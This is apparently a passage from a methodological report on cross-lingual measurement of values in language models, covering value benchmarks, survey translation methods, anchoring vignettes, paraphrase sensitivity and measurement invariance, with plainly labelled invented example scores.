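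Using local statements also makes the languages hard to compare. In one experiment, models disagreed most often in Italian and agreed most often in English. But the Italian set has 22 statements about immigration and the English set has only eight, all from Britain, so the models were responding to different opinions. The statements that the team translated into English allow a better comparison. Five models refused to respond to the German statements 29 times in German and 77 times in English. One of the five, an older Qwen model, produced 257 of the 351 refusals across all languages, so the difference between German and English may come mostly from that model.

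C-VARC is the largest of the three, but it covers only the values on the official list. About 27 percent of its initial rules came from the English-language collections, after a language model had removed rules that didn't fit the official values. Human reviewers then checked 36,000 rules from all sources. They deleted 1,980 as unrelated to the official values and found 204 that conflicted with those values, which reviewers were told to rewrite where possible. This procedure would have tended to remove any value that ordinary Chinese texts expressed but the state had left off its list.

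Some evidence suggests that the surviving rules match Chinese opinion. Five Chinese people who had not worked on C-VARC chose between an option that followed one of its rules, an option that followed an English-language rule, and an irrelevant one. Each of them chose the C-VARC option at least 87.5 percent of the time. On political questions they chose it 86 percent of the time, while three Chinese models chose it 80 to 86 percent of the time and four American models 25 to 47 percent. But five people are far too few to represent a country, especially on politics.

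Wu and colleagues also calculate that CMoralEval covers only 28 percent of their 50 narrower values. That figure depends on measuring coverage against their own list. Filial piety, for example, is one of CMoralEval's five principles but isn't one of the twelve official values.

### Filial duty, *ubuntu* and honor

Of these tests, CMoralEval comes closest to a native test of filial duty. Its definition of filial piety includes love, support and reverence for parents and ancestors, which is much broader than the obedience in MFQ-2. The definition also includes loyalty to the ruler and love of country, as the *Xiaojing* did.

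Yu and colleagues reported scores by area of life, such as family, work and the internet, but not for filial piety. Only 12 percent of the questions concern the family, and the published example is about a grandmother who teaches children to cook. But the annotators recorded which principle each bad option violated, so a researcher with those labels could score the questions about filial piety separately.

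*UbuntuGuard* (2026) contains conversations in ten African languages, developed from questions supplied by experts. Each reply has a label showing whether it breaks a given safety policy. Despite its name, the dataset is not a test of *ubuntu*, and a model could follow every policy without having *ubuntu* as a value.

*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) uses the concept more directly, to adapt a model for therapy. It divides *ubuntu* into connectedness, competency and consciousness. Competency includes responsibility and good behavior towards the community as well as personal success. Someone could write test items for each part, but the division comes from a scholarly framework, and Gade's interviews suggest that not all ordinary South Africans would divide *ubuntu* this way.

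Honor is not among the principles of CMoralEval, the topics of CIVICS or the values of C-Voices, so a model could take all three tests without answering anything like the question about Elif.

### Asking for the moral of a story

Researchers can also let people answer in their own words instead of fixing the categories in advance. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and machine-translated each summary into all the other languages. Three people wrote down the moral of each story in each language, producing 588 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task.

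The answers varied widely. After reading the Korean story, a German speaker wrote that fate takes strange paths, and a Dutch speaker wrote that fate always finds you. GPT-4o's answers for the same story included one about selfless love and another about self-sacrifice.

The larger models' answers were also more alike across languages than people's. GPT-4o's moral for one story used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Among people, two morals by speakers of the same language were barely more similar than two by speakers of different languages. Readers generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to people's.

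Wu and Piper had two language models label the morals by which of Schwartz's ten values they expressed. The table shows the share of morals that fitted none of the ten.

| Model that did the labeling | Morals by people | Morals by GPT-4o and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The two labelers disagree far too much to support the conclusion that Schwartz's list misses a third of human values. Some of the leftover answers may not express a value. "Fate always finds you," for example, describes how life goes and doesn't recommend anything. People may also hint at a value that a model would name outright, which would make the models' morals easier to label.

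The selection of answers could also have contributed to the gap between people and models. The researchers discarded and replaced about 12 percent of the human morals because they looked AI-written. If every discarded answer had fitted one of the ten values and every replacement had fitted none, this would explain about 12 of GPT-4o's 35.9 points, but it could explain all of Gemini's 4.8. Both labelers' results still support the conclusion that Schwartz's categories describe the models' answers more completely than people's. A researcher who looked only at the labeled morals would miss some of what people wrote but almost nothing of what the models wrote.

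### The case for common categories

If every language had its own test with its own categories, nobody could compare the results. A score for *xiao* in Chinese and a score for *ubuntu* in Zulu don't show which model gives more weight to family. Shared categories have let researchers find patterns that a separate list for each country could not reveal. In studies that Wu and Piper cite, benevolence usually ranks near the top and power near the bottom across cultures, and cultures differ more in how strongly they endorse the less popular values.

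Researchers can also add values to shared lists, as Schwartz did with "face". National prosperity may be worth adding too. Xu and colleagues noticed that it was missing from Schwartz's list by comparing that list with a local one.

Matching scores on a values test show agreement only on the values the test includes. Suppose people in two countries give identical ratings to all ten of Schwartz's values, but people in one of them also care a great deal about making their nation strong and honoring their ancestors. A researcher could correctly report that the two countries agree on the ten values, but would need to know that the list left out nothing important before reporting that they have the same values.

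## How can values be compared when no equivalent word exists?

When a questionnaire uses a word that has no equivalent in the target language, the most obvious remedy is to hire more translators. The European Values Study did this for its 2017 survey, using a procedure called TRAPD after its five steps.

The European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* describes five steps for translating a questionnaire. In the translation step, two or more people each draft a version independently. In the review, they compare their drafts with a reviewer and settle on one. An adjudicator, often the same reviewer, then checks it against the original and approves it. In many countries, a small group then answers the questionnaire as a pretest, and the team corrects the wording. For documentation, the team keeps the drafts, comments and decisions so that others can see why it chose each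 word.

Independent drafts expose choices that a single translator might not notice making. *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), the Michigan guide's chapter on this method, describes a survey item about "employees" who pretend to be sick. In one country's language, the literal equivalent covered only office staff, so the team wrote "employees and workers". The chapter no longer recommends back-translation.

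The method requires paying a second translator and holding several meetings, though Mohler and colleagues point out that translation is a very small part of a survey's budget. A team can save money by dividing the questions among translators, but then each question has only one draft.

When no equivalent word exists, the chapter recommends using the best available approximation and noting clearly that it is not fully equivalent. Independent drafts are little help when every translator makes the same choice. Two translators would probably both choose *bu daode* for "immoral", for example. A pretest could still reveal the difference in meaning, but only if someone asked people what the word made them think of.

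### Rewriting the original

Researchers can also change the English. Schwartz and the European Social Survey did this with his Human Values Scale, a set of portraits the survey used in its first eleven rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 items instead of 21, uses one sentence per item instead of two, and replaces "he" or "she" with "this person".

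Before settling the English text, the team had translators try translating it into German, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian. Translators received notes on the intended meaning. For example, to "develop" one's own opinions means to build them up independently. They could use the notes to choose words but could not add them to the questions.

Interviews with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian revealed a problem that could not have been found with a dictionary. Some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they had since become, so the team added the word "now" to the introduction.

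The old item on hedonism, which used the troublesome word "spoil", now reads "It is important to this person to enjoy life's pleasures," which should be easier to translate. But the item on humility may have become harder. It used to describe the person as humble and modest and as trying not to attract attention. Now it reads only "It is important to this person to be humble," so a translator has to find one word for "humble", and if the choice is poor, readers have no description of behavior to correct it.

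The revision also prevents researchers from comparing new scores directly with those from earlier rounds. When Sommer and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested the new scale for measurement invariance. That test will be difficult for the 19 narrower values because 18 of them have only one item each, and the usual methods compare several items. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a way to test a single item, but recommends it only when a longer scale isn't available.

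### Describing the act

A more drastic change is to remove the loaded word. A researcher could describe a son who earns a good salary but refuses to pay for his mother's medicine, and ask how wrong this is instead of asking whether he lacks *xiao*. "Salary" and "medicine" are much easier to translate than *xiao*. Berniūnas and colleagues did this in Shenyang when they left out *daode*.

A researcher would still have to translate "wrong" to ask the question, and the son's refusal is only one small part of *xiao*. The researcher would need more stories, about obedience, visits and care for graves, and would have to decide how many of each to include. The same act can also have different consequences, since refusing to pay is much less serious where the state provides medicine for free.

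The political science paper *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) warns that very concrete questions about a broad concept often produce more reliable answers without measuring the concept any better.

### Anchoring vignettes

One solution is to keep the question's wording and measure how people use the answer scale. Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from office, yet the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents did.

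Each person also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, at one extreme, supports an opposition candidate who is about to win and has promised to fix the problem. Moses, at the other, can't vote and suffers in silence. Everyone read about the same Moses, so if people in one country gave him higher ratings, they were probably using the scale more generously.

King and colleagues then replaced people's ratings of themselves with their positions relative to the fictional people. One vignette gives three possible positions (below, equal or above), and *J* vignettes in a clear order give 2*J* + 1, so five vignettes give eleven. On this corrected scale, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese respondents, about 40 percent of whom had rated themselves below Moses.

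The same method could work for duty to parents. Suppose Ana rates her devotion to her parents 4 out of 5 and Bo rates his 3. Both also rate a fictional daughter who visits her parents every Sunday. Ana gives her a 5 and Bo gives her a 2. Ana has rated herself below the daughter and Bo has rated himself above her, so Bo is more devoted than Ana, despite his lower rating.

Researchers usually need five to seven vignettes for each question, although they can save time by giving the vignettes to only some respondents. The method also assumes that people judge themselves and the fictional characters by the same standard, and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way.

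The second assumption is a serious problem for moral words. If the vignettes described Mei, who cares for her parents but defies them, and Lan, who obeys but neglects them, people could easily disagree about which sister was more filial, leaving no common order to use as a scale. Anchoring vignettes can correct for a top answer that sounds too mild in translation, but not for a question whose meaning changes in translation.

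### Local words and local questions

An English questionnaire could keep the word *xiao* and explain it as the respect, care and support that children owe their parents. This would avoid the religious sound of "filial piety". But Chinese respondents would be reacting to a familiar word and English speakers to an explanation, and the researchers would have to decide whether that explanation should mention obedience. A definition in Wierzbicka's basic vocabulary would be easier to translate but even longer. The word *xiao*, like "filial piety", might also make English speakers think of China.

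Schwartz's new scale takes the opposite approach and measures "face" with "It is important to this person never to be humiliated," which leaves out the borrowed sense of the word. Keeping the local word seems more useful in reports than in questions. Reporting a score for *xiaoshun* is less likely to mislead readers than reporting one for "filial piety".

Researchers can also add local questions to a shared set. This makes the questionnaire longer, but they can then check whether a model that agrees with people on the shared questions also agrees with them on what those questions leave out.

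Some evidence from knowledge tests suggests that local questions are worth writing. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models a translated American exam and tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared how the translated exam and the local tests ranked the models, using a scale where 1 means an identical order. Agreement was as high as 0.89 for tests based on a school curriculum, but only 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. After they accounted for model size and language skill, scores on the translated exam helped predict scores on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but did not significantly help predict scores on the Swedish facts test. The facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

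### One duty in four wordings

Researchers can also give a language model the same item in dozens of wordings, which few human respondents would tolerate. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and combined the answers. Models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" had a capital letter. Combining the answers gives a steadier average but hides how much the wording mattered, so it is better to report both the average and the variation across wordings.

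The item "Doing one's duty to one's parents is an important virtue" has more than one defensible Chinese translation. One translator might use *xiaoshun fumu*, "being *xiaoshun* to one's parents". Another might prefer *dui fumu jin yiwu*, "fulfilling one's obligations to one's parents", which keeps the idea of duty but sounds more formal and a little legal. The item also needs a second English wording, because a paraphrase can change a model's answer within one language.

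The researcher chooses the wordings before seeing any results and gives each one to the model 100 times, in separate conversations. Different groups of native speakers also rate each wording, and their ratings serve as reference answers. The scores in this table are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Wording | Model's average | Speakers' average |
|---|---|---|
| "Doing one's duty to one's parents" | 3.9 | 3.8 |
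| "Meeting one's obligations to one's parents" | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| *Xiaoshun fumu* | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| *Dui fumu jin yiwu* | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The model averages 3.8 in English and 4.3 in Chinese, a difference of 0.5. But a researcher who used only one wording per language could have found a difference as small as 0.1 (4.0 minus 3.9) or as large as 0.9 (4.6 minus 3.7). The two Chinese wordings are 0.6 apart, which is more than the average difference between the languages.

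Variation between repeated runs adds a smaller uncertainty. If the ratings for each wording have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error for the 0.5-point difference is about 0.1. A fair report would therefore give the result as "0.5 points higher in Chinese, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the wording and a margin of error of 0.1 from repeated runs." Running the model 10,000 times per wording would shrink the margin of error to 0.01 but would not narrow the range across wordings.

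The model's ratings are within 0.1 of the speakers' for every wording, so it seems to respond to *xiaoshun* much as Chinese speakers do. If speakers had given both Chinese wordings 4.5, the model's 4.0 for the second would need an explanation. The researcher would also have to report which Chinese speakers gave the ratings.

Two wordings per language give only a rough idea of the range, and a plainly bad translation would exaggerate it. Rejected drafts from a team translation would be a good source of more wordings, since competent translators wrote them without knowing how the model would respond.

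Levy Yeyati and colleagues came close to this design by using three versions of the Political Compass. GPT-3.5 shifted to the right economically in French with every version, and with the official one the shift was more than four times the standard deviation between runs, so this result is solid. The difference between Spanish and French for Qwen-2.5 changed direction with the wording, so its true direction is unknown. The team recommends reporting each language separately and stating which version of the questionnaire produced the scores.

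### Do the answers go together as people's do?

Two groups can have the same average answers even if their answers form different patterns. People who want religion to play a larger part in society may also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match people's average answer to both questions even if its own answers showed no such link, or a much stronger one.

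Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposed a measure of this called self-correlation distance. He calculated how strongly people's answers to each pair of questions correlated, then did the same for a model, treating each conversation as one respondent. The distance measures how far apart the two sets of correlations are.

Suppose three questions ask about supporting one's parents, obeying them and honoring them after death. The three pairs have correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 among people and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in a model (all invented). The differences are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Counting each pair once:

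distance = √(0.4² + 0.6² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.0

The model gives nearly the same answer about all three duties, while people often accept one and reject another. Even so, the model's average answers could be identical to people's. The distance between the model and people depends on the number of questions and the scaling, so it is only meaningful when compared with another distance.

Libovický used the distances between countries as a baseline for judging how far models are from people. He gave four fairly small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. Distances between the people of different countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while distances between models and people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. In its best setup, a Mistral model gave average answers about as close to Americans' as those of people in some other Western countries, but its overall distance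 from Americans was still 1.62 because its answers were too tightly linked to one another. One possible reason is that the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could see its earlier replies, though people also remember theirs.

He also found that comparisons of averages became stable after about 100 runs, and comparisons of whole distributions after several hundred. Many earlier studies had used between one and ten runs.

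A close match between patterns can also be misleading. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored how closely models' answers to a questionnaire about engagement at work matched the human pattern, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.86, but a random baseline averaged 0.76, and only 27 of 37 models did significantly better than chance.

### Are models a population?

Psychologists test for invariance by studying how answers vary among many people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that nobody has established what corresponds to "many people" for language models. A model could count as one individual, a whole population, or something else. They compare giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

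Repeated runs of one model are the easiest substitute for people, but they may differ only by chance. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) varied the prompts given to each model and still found too little random individual variation for a conventional factor analysis, the kind of method invariance tests rely on.

Researchers can use many models instead. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave over 100 models math and general knowledge questions in up to 11 languages. On the math questions, item difficulty was moderately consistent across languages, at 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. How well each item separated strong models from weak ones was much less consistent, at about 0.18. That property corresponds to an item's loading, so equal loadings would have been a poor assumption. The team could also identify particular items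 that became unusually easy or hard in translation, and a researcher who doubts the translation of a moral word would want to do the same.

But a hundred models are less independent of one another than a hundred people. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard come from very few originals. The models may also differ for reasons that have little to do with the trait being measured.

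Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality test that includes opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, but models that gave high ratings to one kind of statement tended to give high ratings to the other as well. A general preference for one end of the scale explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. The most capable models showed less of this bias but still more than people did.

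Their method gives value tests a simple check. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint, a researcher can separate the value from the preference for high numbers:

value = 3 + (rating of statement − rating of its opposite) / 2

preference for high numbers = (rating of statement + rating of its opposite) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model, using a five-point agreement scale, rates "Grown children should look after their parents" 4 in English and 5 in Chinese, and "Grown children owe their parents nothing" 2 in English and 3 in Chinese. Reversing the second rating and averaging it with the first gives a score of 4 for this duty in both languages. The average of the original ratings rises from 3, the midpoint of the scale, to 4, so the bias toward high numbers rises from 0 to 1. The first statement alone would have suggested stronger support for the duty in Chinese. The opposite statement needs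 a good translation too, or the check will introduce a new error.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance even when comparing people. Didenko and colleagues point out that Welzel, who created a widely used index of "emancipative values", rejects the demand for strict invariance. Another political scientist, Sokolov, found that only one part of that index was comparable across countries. It would be odd to reject every comparison between models for failing a standard that the human survey also fails.

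The four-wording experiment avoids much of this dispute because it needs only one model. The researcher changes only the wording and records the result. If the invented scores were real, they would show that this model rates *xiaoshun* 0.6 points higher than fulfilling one's obligations. They would not show that the model has a sense of filial duty, or that other models have the same gap.
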